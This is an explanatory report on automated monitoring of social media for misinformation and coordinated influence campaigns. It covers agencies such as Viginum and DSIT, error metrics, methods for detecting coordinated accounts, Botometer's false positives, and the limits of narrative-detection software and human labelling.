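# Automated monitoring of social media for misinformation and influence campaigns: accuracy, false positives and surveillance

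## What is monitored, by whom, and how errors are counted

Governments, social media companies, contractors and researchers use software to scan public posts for false stories and for groups of accounts that work together to spread them. The practice grew after about 2016, when public pressure over organised falsehoods pushed the large platforms to act, and states have since built their own systems. France created an agency, Viginum, in 2021. By the end of 2024 it employed 56 people and collected public posts from 16 named services, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and a video-game forum, according to its activity report (Viginum, 2025). The British government has a National Security Online Information Team and a prototype data platform meant to serve several departments.

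Automated monitoring systems flag posts or accounts that somebody should look at. What a flag means depends on what the system's developers set out to detect, which differs between systems.

### The terms, and the quarrels over them

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is the part of it that someone spreads with intent to deceive, though official definitions vary. Pamment's *RESIST 3*, the British government's handbook for its communications staff, limits "misinformation" to verifiably false statements that people share without meaning to mislead, and adds "malinformation" for true facts twisted to mislead. A plain statement of opinion falls outside all of these categories. *Countering disinformation*, by Sessa, Miguel Serrano and colleagues, also defines disinformation by intent to deceive, and points out that a government's disagreement with a statement does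 not make it disinformation. *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), the privacy notice of the monitoring team at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), instead defines disinformation as information that someone deliberately creates to cause harm. That definition could cover an accurate exposé written to bring down a minister, which the other definitions of disinformation would exclude.

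Posts rarely reveal intent, so researchers who label examples for software tend to use a looser test. Under the annotation rules in *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a message counts if it could plausibly function as a disinformation narrative, even if it misleads by omission rather than by outright falsehood. Rules this broad will also cover some honest but one-sided arguments.

Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, think the concept of disinformation focuses too heavily on content. A network of fake accounts can make a politician look popular using only true statements. They also don't judge posts against a single objective truth, because accepted facts change. Health authorities, for example, took time to accept that the coronavirus spreads through the air. They would instead ask whether a claim reflects a genuine effort to ground it in evidence.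 *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) goes further and concludes that there is no reliable way to measure how much misinformation exists, because identifying it depends so much on context. This is a fair objection to counts of misinformation in general, but it has less force against particular fabrications, which can be recognised as false without a theory of truth. In June 2024, for example, someone registered a copy of the French governing coalition's campaign site that promised €100 to people who voted for the coalition.

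A narrative is a general message that many separate posts express in different words, such as "sanctions only hurt Europe". *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) uses the researcher Dennison's definition of narratives as selective depictions of reality that people can apply to many situations and that often include a causal claim. Narratives appeal to people more through emotion and identity than through accuracy, according to *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026). Analysts or their software usually assign posts to categories in a fixed list, called a narrative taxonomy. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) describes the difficulty of charting how narratives spread over time with 456 categories.

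The remaining terms describe behaviour. An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort by a state or other group to shape public discussion. Coordinated behaviour means accounts acting alike more often, or closer in time, than independent users would. It is called coordinated inauthentic behaviour when the accounts hide who runs them or what they are for.

Facebook introduced that last phrase in July 2018 and has since changed what it means. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes. The first definition covered people or pages working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A second, in October 2019, required fake accounts to be central to the effort. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok reserved seats en masse for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away.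 Facebook's head of security commented that the company would not have acted on it, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and misled no Facebook users. In 2021 the company added a separate category for harmful networks of mostly genuine users. Platforms also classify the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit considered it low-quality, one-sided content that broke no rule.

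Academic definitions of coordination are no more settled. Mannocci and colleagues found that they tend to follow the technique the researchers used, so coordination can mean similarity, synchrony or shared intent, depending on the paper. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) tests Facebook's concept of coordinated inauthentic behavior on the novel *Ender's Game*, in which siblings argue with each other online under false names until a real public takes up the debate. It is unclear whether those readers are then part of something inauthentic. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) raises the more practical question of how many accounts it takes for behavior to count as coordinated.

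### One post on its way through

Suppose a heating engineer in Lyon posts on X one evening in January: "Gas bill doubled since the sanctions. Moscow is fine. We're the ones freezing." The wording comes from her union branch, which asked members to post it at six o'clock. Her own bill has risen by 60 per cent. The monitoring system in this example combines what French and British officials and platform researchers describe.

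Software first copies the engineer's post because it is public; Viginum does not collect from closed groups or private messages. Until February 2026, the agency could collect only from services with more than five million monthly visitors in France, and had to delete the data within four months. A new decree removed the threshold and lengthened the retention period. Nicolas Roche, the official who oversees Viginum, explained at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026) that some operations start on smaller platforms. DSIT typically holds raw samples for up to three months, and acknowledges that they may happen to include people's political opinions, as the engineer's post does.

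The next step is to filter posts by language and keyword. Pamment advises British officials that following hashtags, keywords and media outlets is often more appropriate than following individuals. *Studying Disinformation Narratives* notes that keywords can handle large volumes of posts but miss nuance. For example, a filter for "sanctions" catches her post but also complaints about football bans, and it misses a neighbour's post saying "they cut us off from cheap gas".

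A classifier then assigns the text to the taxonomy category "sanctions only hurt Europe". Other software compares her account with the rest. Mannocci and colleagues describe each action by its type, target, content and time, and the software looks for accounts whose records match too closely. Viginum has tools that find near-identical text even after it has been reworded or translated. In this example, they find forty accounts posting the same three sentences within ten minutes.

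Britain's tax authority set up alerts triggered by the volume of discussion and by the output of key journalists, newspapers and influencers. This is how it noticed a false rumour about a tax on second-hand sales, which it answered with corrections and a myth-busting video.

A person then reviews the material. Pamment warns reviewers against judging from isolated signs, because many suspicious behaviours also occur in legitimate debate, and suggests grading each conclusion as low, medium or high confidence. Large platforms add more automated steps before human review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small, fast models screen most posts, large language models assess the ambiguous ones, and human reviewers work from summaries of the evidence, with appeals afterwards.

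The reviewer in our case can close the file, mention the cluster in a briefing, open an investigation into who runs the forty accounts, or send forty links to X and suggest that they break its rules.

### Four questions in one flag

The system has touched on four questions: whether the claim is false, whether the post expresses the narrative, whether the accounts are coordinated, and who is behind them. In the engineer's case, the claim is false (the bill did not double), the post expresses the narrative, and the accounts are coordinated, with a union branch in Lyon behind them. A reviewer who stops after the third question sees something that looks very much like an influence operation.

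The answers diverge as soon as one fact changes. If her bill had really doubled, the claim about it would be true, but the post would still express the narrative. If a foreign contractor's fake accounts had copied her accurate post, the campaign could be deceptive even if every sentence in it were true. If she had acted on her own and written that Brussels was about to ban radiators, the claim would be false, but there would be no coordination to find.

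Coordination is a particularly poor indicator of deceit, since activists often coordinate openly and a liar can act alone with one fake account. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* reported that nobody had yet managed to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically. Five years later, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) still described only limited results on that task, though it reported good results for detecting coordination itself. Scholars also disagree about what counts as inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues class Arab Spring protesters who hid their names from the police as inauthentic but harmless. Malkamäki and colleagues consider concealing a name to be misrepresentation only if the person pretends to be somebody else.

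Monitors can detect a campaign without being able to tell who is behind it. Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum found a network of websites and fake accounts, which it named Rokh Solis, disparaging the left-wing party La France Insoumise. Hebrew characters in site metadata and the location of some accounts pointed to Israel. But Anne-Sophie Dhiver, the agency's deputy head, told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that its open-source methods could not identify whoever might have commissioned the work. Pamment likewise notes that an analyst may be sure a post is disinformation but have little idea who is spreading it or why.

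French law deals with the problem by demanding several answers at once. To count as foreign digital interference, an operation must involve a foreign actor, manifestly inaccurate or misleading content, and artificial or automated distribution that is massive and deliberate, and it must threaten the nation's fundamental interests. Roche played down the content criterion and said that Viginum is no "ministry of truth". The European Union's concept of foreign information manipulation likewise centres on behaviour, as EU DisinfoLab (2023) notes. Requiring all four conditions does shrink the pile. Viginum reports 259 inauthentic phenomena, of which it tied 174 to foreign interference, leaving 85 that looked artificial and did not meet the full test. (Its report prints the figures under 2024; the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique,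 français et européen* (2026), from a state planning body, gives them as totals since 2021.)

Even so, the categories leave room for judgement. In March 2026 Roche told deputies that non-state actors from the American MAGA movement persistently conduct interference operations in France. In June Dhiver said that the same movement's activity is open, so it counts as influence rather than interference and falls outside Viginum's remit.

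### Who can do what with a flag

Only the platform can take a post down or suspend an account. According to Pédech's interview with Dhiver, the French agency Viginum cannot order removals, so it reports accounts that break a platform's terms, and the platform is free to ignore it. DSIT may send links to platforms, which decide under their own policies. In *Internet*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) adds that the British data platform "is not used to restrict freedom of expression". State agencies can also denounce an operation publicly, brief ministers or pass evidence to election authorities.

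Contractors do much of the technical work. DSIT says Crisp Thinking helps its team analyse social media, and its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *The Counter Disinformation Data Project*, lists a contract variation with the AI company Faculty. Service providers on the British data platform may process personal data only on the department's instructions, according to DSIT's *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023).

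Academics and journalists have no power over accounts, but others act on what they publish. Viginum's 2024 report on Matriochka, a pro-Russian operation, built on work by the Russian collective antibot4navalny and two non-governmental organisations. Matriochka's accounts sent fabricated reports to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, which Viginum believes was probably meant to swamp them with work. Publicising such operations carries a risk, since Dhiver thinks they aim less to persuade people than to get talked about.

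### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a genuine user, true claim or ordinary opinion that the system flags. A false negative is something it should have flagged but did not. To count either, someone must first label which items should be flagged. These labels are called the ground truth. The table gives invented results for a classifier that searches 1,000 posts for the claim "sanctions only hurt Europe".

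| Label from human annotators | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expresses the narrative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not express it | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, here 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the items the system was meant to find that it did find, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything.

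Simple accuracy is far higher, at 97 per cent, but this means little because software that flagged nothing would score 95 per cent. The false positive rate is also easy to misread. The software flagged only 20 of the 950 innocent posts, about 2 per cent, yet those 20 make up a third of all flags. The gap between the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong widens as the base rate (the share of posts that really are what the software is looking for) falls.

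F1 also doesn't show how a classifier trades false positives against missed posts. A more cautious classifier might flag 38 of the same 1,000 posts, 32 of them correctly, and miss 18 others. Its F1 would also be 0.73, but it would wrongly flag 6 posts rather than 20, which matters a good deal to the people who wrote them.

These measures depend on the labels annotators assign. Kath and colleagues report, from earlier work on implicitly toxic statements, that annotators agree only moderately about harm and intent in subtle cases. If a second team decided that ten of the twenty false positives do express the narrative, precision and recall would both become 83 per cent without any change to the software.

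A score on one question also does not carry over to another. The engineer's post is one of the 40 correct flags because it expresses the narrative. If all 60 flagged posts came from genuine people like her, the classifier would still have a precision of 67 per cent for detecting narratives, but zero for detecting influence operations.

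## How well software finds coordinated accounts

To find coordination, software groups accounts by what they do and when, and mostly ignores what their posts claim. It grouped the forty accounts in the Lyon example this way. Researchers moved from judging single accounts to judging groups because a careful operator can make each account look ordinary but still needs the accounts to push the same material.

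### From posts to clusters

The software first turns posts into a list of actions. Each entry records an account, a time, a type of action and the item involved. One post can produce several entries. If Alice writes "#gasbill @john" at 18:00, the list gains one entry for the hashtag and another for the mention. Other common actions are sharing a link, replying to a post and reposting it.

Next, the software links any two accounts that acted on the same item, even if they do not follow each other and have never interacted. This is useful because covert operators have good reason to avoid visible ties. The links form a network of accounts, often a separate one for each type of action.

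A link between two accounts is weak evidence of coordination on its own, since thousands of strangers use the same hashtag during a football match. So the software gives each link a weight. The simplest weight is a count of shared items, usually limited to actions within a fixed time window. The length of the window is largely arbitrary. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, compared methods with windows ranging from ten seconds to seven days.

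Another common weight measures how much two accounts' full lists of items overlap, with rare items counting for more. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. Busy accounts, however, overlap by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, calculated this effect for hashtags in data on a Cuban operation. Two accounts that had each used ten hashtags would typically score about 0.2 by chance, and two that had each used 500 would score above 0.9. A fixed cut-off therefore flags many people who just post often.

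The software then drops the weakest links and runs a clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of accounts with many strong links to each other and few to accounts outside the group. These algorithms nearly always return groups, whether or not anybody coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method assigns every genuine account to some cluster, and that a human analyst is needed to tell a malicious group from a grassroots one.

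### A weight that fades with time

Iannucci and colleagues tried to do without fixed windows. They started from a model of scientific co-authorship by the physicist Mark Newman, in which a paper with two authors ties them together more strongly than a paper with a hundred. They added a term that shrinks as the time between two actions grows. For accounts u and v and one type of action, the weight is:

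w(u,v) = Σₖ Σ_Δt e^(−β·Δt) ÷ (nₖ − 1)

Here k runs over the items that both accounts used, and nₖ is the number of accounts that used item k. Δt is the time between one account's action and the other's next action on the same item. The constant β sets how fast the weight fades.

Suppose three accounts use the hashtag #gasbill and nobody else does. A posts at 18:00, B at 18:02 and C at 18:30. With β at 0.1 per minute, and nₖ − 1 equal to 2, the weights are:

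| Pair | Gap in minutes | e^(−0.1 × gap) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 2 | 0.819 | 0.409 |
| B and C | 28 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| A and C | 30 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

The link between A and B is more than ten times as strong as either account's link to C. If A used the hashtag again at 18:03, that would add a second one-minute gap, between B's post and A's new one, and raise the weight to 0.862. Links weaken as more accounts use a hashtag. If 1,001 accounts had used this one, the original weight between A and B would be only 0.0008. If β were zero, time would not matter and all three pairs would score 0.5.

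Iannucci and colleagues chose β by trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that gave the most sharply separated clusters. They did this separately for each type of action, because people repost faster than they pick up hashtags, and then clustered all the networks together. A weakness of this rule is that random networks can also appear to have well-separated clusters, as Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*.

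### Twenty methods on 26 operations

The new method was almost perfect on simulated data with six coordinated accounts hidden among forty ordinary ones. The harder test used a public collection by Seckin and colleagues that covers 26 operations on Twitter (now X). Each dataset contains accounts that Twitter removed for taking part in an operation, plus control accounts belonging to ordinary users who discussed similar topics in the same period. The datasets vary greatly in size. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) excluded nearly inactive accounts, which left one Russian operation with 4 accounts against 555 controls and one from the United Arab Emirates with 3,349 against 6,638.

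Iannucci and colleagues ran 20 methods, including five versions of their own, on all 26 datasets. According to the figures in the 2026 paper, the best median F1 score was 0.39, from an older method that links accounts that use the same hashtag within five minutes of each other. The new time-weighted method reached 0.34 on retweets.

The new method did better on weighted precision, a measure that the method's inventors designed. Suppose a method returns one cluster of 10 accounts that all belong to the operation and another of 40 accounts, of which 10 belong to it. Half of the 20 operation accounts are in a cluster that is 100 per cent operation and half are in one that is 25 per cent, so weighted precision is the average, 0.625. An analyst who has already found one bad account can use the measure to judge how much to suspect the accounts grouped with it.

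Weighted precision ignores accounts that a method leaves ungrouped, so a method that paired two operation accounts and isolated all the rest would score a perfect 1. This matters for the result because the combined version of the new method tended to produce very pure clusters that contained only a small part of the operation.

The table gives each method's average rank among the 20 on weighted precision, where 1 would mean first place on every operation.

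| Method | Mentions | Hashtags | Retweets | Links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same item within five minutes | 3.4 | 5.6 | – | 10.0 |
| Same item within five minutes, weak links dropped | 5.3 | 8.9 | – | 13.0 |
| Time-weighted | 8.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

The combined version, which uses all four types of action, ranked 3.1. The five-minute method applied to mentions ranked just below it, but beat it when Iannucci and colleagues averaged ranks over all six measures.

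The type of action matters at least as much as the method. The same five-minute rule performs near the top on mentions but is mediocre on shared links, and a method that counts shared retweets found nothing in the Iranian campaigns. The best reason to combine types of action is that an analyst facing a new operation does not know which one its accounts will share. Stricter settings did not help. Dropping weak links between accounts worsened the ranking for every type of action, and a ten-second window for retweets did worse than a sixty-second one.

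Pote and colleagues object to making every weight depend on timing. Accounts in the same campaign may act at different times, so synchronized activity is good evidence of coordination, but a lack of it is only weak evidence against coordination.

### The score picks its own cluster

The F1 figures above depend on information that an analyst would not have. A method may return hundreds of clusters, and the evaluators compare each one with the list of removed accounts and report the F1 of the best match. An analyst without that list has to choose which clusters to investigate, and may pick one that is only a football supporters' club. A median of 0.39 is therefore closer to a ceiling than to the result an analyst should expect.

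Iannucci and colleagues (2026) report higher scores from a new method, with a median F1 of 0.62 for reposts of the same post and 0.40 across all single types of action. Both figures come from the most favourable of four ways of modelling chance. The researchers helped this method too, by supplying the number of operation accounts to look for.

Pooling all types of action gave a typical precision between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the model of chance used. Most of the accounts in the resulting groups were ordinary users. The paper also reports that nearly every network contained a group of accounts more tightly linked than chance would produce, even when that group had little to do with the operation. A dense cluster is therefore weak evidence of an influence operation.

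Two other studies avoid the problem by ranking every account from most to least suspicious. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen operation account ranks above a randomly chosen control account (0.5 if the ranking is random).

Pote and colleagues scored each account by how many different behaviours tied it unusually closely to another account. With five behaviours, the median AUC across the 26 operations was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Adding the app each account used to post raised it to 0.64.

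Silva and colleagues tested eight ways of combining evidence from retweets, hashtags and links. The best had a mean AUC of about 0.75, but its results varied widely between operations. It separated the accounts in a Venezuelan operation from ordinary users perfectly and scored 0.97 on a Cuban one. On one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, which means it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. Only nine of the 26 operations had enough active accounts for the test, and even in those nine, about half of the operation accounts did too little to be scored. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 accounts could be scored.

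| Study | Operations | Help from the labels | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Iannucci and colleagues, 2025 | 26 | They select the cluster to score | Median F1 of 0.39 for the best of 20 methods |
| Iannucci and colleagues, 2026 | 26 | They give the size of the group | Median F1 of 0.40, or 0.62 on reposts |
| Pote and colleagues | 26 | None | Median AUC of 0.64 |
| Silva and colleagues | 9 | None | Mean AUC of 0.75 for the best of eight versions |

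F1 and AUC measure different things, so the last column is not a ranking. Across the studies, some operations are easy to find, while these methods can barely detect others. An analyst can't know in advance which kind she is dealing with.

### Did states coordinate with one another?

Comparison with control accounts can overturn a finding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 84,262 accounts from Twitter's archive in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* and concluded that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their operations. They counted retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had linked to different states. Cuban accounts, for instance, directed 6,649 interactions at other states' accounts and 742,654 at each other.

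The study assumed that every interaction between state-linked accounts was coordinated. But accounts that post about the same events sometimes retweet one another without coordinating. To identify coordination, researchers need to know how often this happens among unconnected accounts.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, made that comparison with the control accounts from the 26 datasets. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspicion score for each foreign operation. The score is the share of the account's retweets (or replies) that went to that operation, multiplied by the ratio of those retweets (or replies) to the operation's original posts. An account that retweeted 100 times, ten of them from a foreign operation with 200 original posts, would score 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The score is meant to be higher for a quiet account that engages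 mostly with a small foreign campaign than for a very active one that engages occasionally with a large campaign.

They also measured five kinds of similarity: shared retweets, shared links, shared hashtags, retweets within ten seconds, and similar wording. They then ran 197 tests, covering each pair of states and each kind of similarity, to see whether operation accounts scored higher than control accounts.

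No pair of states showed a statistically significant difference. Qatar's operation and the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation had looked connected in the raw totals. But when their retweets were compared with the controls, the p-value was 0.49, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

This removes the statistical evidence for the claim, at least where the two studies overlap, but it does not prove that states never cooperate. The re-test omits six of the thirteen states, including Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, because the collection has no control accounts for them. A test that compares whole groups of accounts could also miss a few go-betweens. Pantè and colleagues note that choosing controls by hashtag may capture conversations broader or narrower than the operation's own.

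States' operations may resemble one another partly because they share suppliers. Pote and colleagues found 48 posting apps, whose names all began with "erased", in operations linked to twelve countries and regions, including Mexico and China. They think the apps probably belonged to a commercial service that different clients rented, but they could not confirm this.

### Botometer and the trouble with scoring single accounts

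Before network analysis became the main approach, many researchers scored accounts one at a time to find bots (automated accounts). The best-known tool was Botometer, originally called BotOrNot. It used more than 1,000 features of an account, such as its age, posting rate and the sentiment of its posts. Its developers trained it on 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human. Botometer gave any Twitter account a score from 0 to 5, and researchers usually treated accounts scoring above 2.5 as bots.

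Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested it on accounts whose nature was not in doubt. In May 2019 it classed these shares as bots:

- 10.5 per cent of NASA-related accounts
- 12 per cent of Nobel laureates
- 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists
- 35.9 per cent of staff at the German news agency dpa

It also mistook bots for humans, misclassifying 36 per cent of a set of known bots from *New Scientist* and 60.7 per cent of the bots collected by the website Botwiki.

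In April 2018 Botometer classed 47 per cent of members of the US Congress as bots, and a year later only 0.4 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added the politicians' accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement on this benchmark does not show how well the tool classifies accounts outside its training data.

Lists of famous people are not a fair sample of Twitter, so Gallwitz and Kreil also checked how the tool performed in published research. One study had reported that bots made up 9.9 per cent of the followers of German political parties during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same unusually strict threshold of 3.8, the tool labelled 51.8 per cent of followers, or 270,572 accounts, as bots. They examined 109 of these accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had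 posted only once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. A single post was enough to give a new account a score near the maximum.

The second study examined posts about vaccines, and its authors shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. They included paediatricians, public health officials and a kidney department in Nebraska. At least two people were listed because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog that contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation, but not to spread claims against vaccines.

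Part of the problem is how researchers used the scores. Counting every account that scores above a threshold as a bot can give almost any total, because lowering the threshold raises the count. To choose the right threshold, a researcher would already need to know roughly how many bots there are, which is what she is trying to measure.

Gallwitz and Kreil audited only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so their samples can measure its precision but not how many bots it missed. They conclude that the best estimate for the number of bots among the German parties' followers is zero. But finding none in 109 flagged accounts is statistically compatible with up to about 3 per cent of the flagged accounts being bots, or more than 7,000 accounts. They also wrote that they had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious bot that posed as a human to sway opinion. Researchers have since found a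 network of 1,140 bots that posted with the help of ChatGPT, though it promoted cryptocurrency scams rather than political views.

Tools like Botometer need a steady supply of account data, and Pote and colleagues note that X has made access extremely expensive for researchers. Bot detection research continues, mostly on stored datasets. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents a detector that beat eleven others on two collections of bots driven by language models. One collection contains the ChatGPT network, with 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans, a far more even mix than any real platform is likely to have.

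General-purpose language models can't easily replace specialised detectors. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, gave such models a few examples and asked them to pick out bots in three older datasets. The models' F1 scores were 0.67, 0.66 and 0.52, and BotBuster, a specialised detector, did better on all three datasets. The score of 0.66 was for a 2011 dataset of accounts that its collectors called "content polluters". Gallwitz and Kreil had already objected to using this dataset to train Botometer, because the collectors never claimed that the accounts were automated.

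Even a perfect bot detector would miss influence operations that use people to run their accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) looks for sudden changes in an account's behavior instead. In some campaigns, including one Venezuelan and one Ugandan, the operation's accounts differed only slightly from the control accounts. Detection is especially hard where real people run the accounts, according to the paper.

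### Whose labels are they?

Nearly all the coordination scores in this section measure agreement with Twitter's decisions about which accounts belonged to an operation. From October 2018 onwards, the company published posts from accounts it had removed and linked to an operation, and most of this research uses that data as ground truth. According to Silva and colleagues, the labels don't specify which accounts coordinated with each other. Researchers assume that all the accounts in an operation did.

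A recall of 80 per cent on such data means that a method found 80 per cent of the accounts that Twitter had already caught. Nobody knows how many it would find among those that Twitter missed. Some of the missed accounts may be among the controls, where correctly flagging them counts as a false positive. If Twitter removed any genuine users by mistake, flagging them counts as a correct detection.

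The archive may also favour certain methods. If Twitter caught a campaign because its accounts retweeted in bursts, software that looks for such bursts will do well on that campaign but may do badly on others.

Iannucci and colleagues (2026) found that the crudest models of chance, which treat almost any shared timing as suspicious, recovered the operations best. They suspect this is partly because the way the datasets were put together makes operation accounts easier to tell from controls by timing than they would be in real life. The labels also don't mark genuine groups that organise openly. The Lyon union branch would simply count as forty controls, so the benchmark can't show how often a detector would mistake such a group for an operation.

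Detectors depend on the campaigns they were trained on, which shows most clearly when researchers test them on a different state's accounts. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors on the text of posts, on how the posts spread, or on both. The detectors' mean F1 scores were 0.84 to 0.92 on the same state's accounts but only 0.52 to 0.55 on another state's, which is close to guessing on these evenly balanced tests. Scores also fall when operators adapt to the detector.

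Broader training recovers some of the loss. A detector that Tian and Rizoiu trained on twelve archived campaigns scored 0.62 on states that were not in its training data, and one also trained on simulated accounts scored 0.81. IOHunter, an existing system that combines networks with text, scored 0.79. These results suggest that narrow training data is partly responsible for the poor transfer, but they all come from campaigns that Twitter had found by early 2021.

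Newer data of this kind will be hard to get. Pote and colleagues report that Twitter's archive is no longer available from the company, and X has stopped showing which app an account used to post. Information about the app had raised their median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64.

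## How well software recognises narratives and false claims

The detectors in the last section analyse what accounts do and when. Other software analyses the text of posts, some of it to identify posts that express a known narrative and some to identify false claims.

### Five methods and three posts

Suppose three people post about the narrative "sanctions only hurt Europe" on the same evening. An engineer in Lyon asserts it: "Gas bill doubled since the sanctions. Moscow is fine. We're the ones freezing." A reporter quotes it: "Candidate at tonight's rally in Lille: 'Sanctions only hurt Europe.' Crowd of about 300." An economist rebuts it: "'Sanctions only hurt Europe'? Ask anyone who gets paid in roubles."

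Software that looks for people promoting the narrative should flag only the engineer. The table uses made-up examples, not test results, to show the errors each method is prone to.

| Method | Engineer (asserts) | Reporter (quotes) | Economist (rebuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords "sanctions" and "Europe" | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Similarity of embeddings | Probably missed | Flagged | Flagged |
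| Entailment model | Probably missed | Uncertain | Uncertain, because of the sarcasm |
| Prompted language model | Probably flagged | Depends on the instructions | Probably not flagged |
| Clustering | Grouped with complaints about bills | Grouped with the economist | Grouped with the reporter |

The keyword filter misses the engineer because she never writes "Europe", and it flags the two people who are not promoting anything.

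An embedding model converts a text into a list of hundreds of numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares the list for a post with the list for the narrative using cosine similarity. It multiplies the lists together number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software flags every post that scores above a chosen cut-off.

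Two texts on the same subject can have a high similarity score even if they disagree. *Studying Disinformation Narratives* searched news outlets' tweets for the narrative "Transgender people are harmful to society", with a cut-off of 0.38. One tweet with the opposite sentiment scored 0.590. Three hostile headlines from the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website, scored 0.387, 0.460 and 0.521. Any cut-off high enough to exclude the tweet would also have excluded all three headlines.

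An entailment model takes two texts, here the post and the narrative, and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It should handle rebuttals better because contradiction is one of the possible answers, but the economist's contradiction is sarcastic and the model may interpret the quoted words literally. The engineer's post is difficult because one high gas bill and a remark about Moscow do not strictly imply that sanctions hurt only Europe. Human readers fill in the missing steps because they know the political argument.

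A prompted language model receives the post, a list of narratives and instructions for choosing among them, along with some labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot). It is more likely to fill in the engineer's missing steps. It should match the reporter's post to the narrative if told to check whether the post contains it, but not if told to check whether the author endorses it.

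How well a model detects a narrative also depends on how the narrative is described. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* tested four openly available models on tweets by Chinese, Russian, American and European Union diplomats. Descriptions written by people raised the F1 score by an average of 0.015 compared with titles alone, while descriptions written by language models lowered it by about 0.04. One model expanded a title about the EU's contribution to the world into a paragraph on the pandemic, health care, human rights and cultural heritage, which made the narrative overlap with others on the list.

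Clustering doesn't require a list. It groups posts or claims with similar embeddings, and a language model then summarises each group in a sentence. The reporter's and the economist's posts would probably be grouped together under "Sanctions only hurt Europe". An analyst who treated every post in that group as support for the claim would wrongly include a rebuttal.

### How far people agree on the labels

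Researchers score all these methods against labels from people, who often disagree about narratives. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each flag 10 of the same 100 posts, and five of the flagged posts are the same. They agree on 90 posts. Two people who each flagged a tenth of the posts at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08) by the most that was possible (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), which gives 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, also corrects for chance agreement. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

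In SemEval-2025 Task 10, a public competition, teams built software to assign news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine to narratives and finer sub-narratives. The people who labelled the articles agreed less on the sub-narratives than on the narratives. *Zero-shot narrative detection* gives their agreement, measured by alpha, as 0.449 for narratives and 0.388 for sub-narratives. *From Repetition to Recognition* gives higher figures, 0.571 and 0.480, for PolyNarrative, the collection behind the competition.

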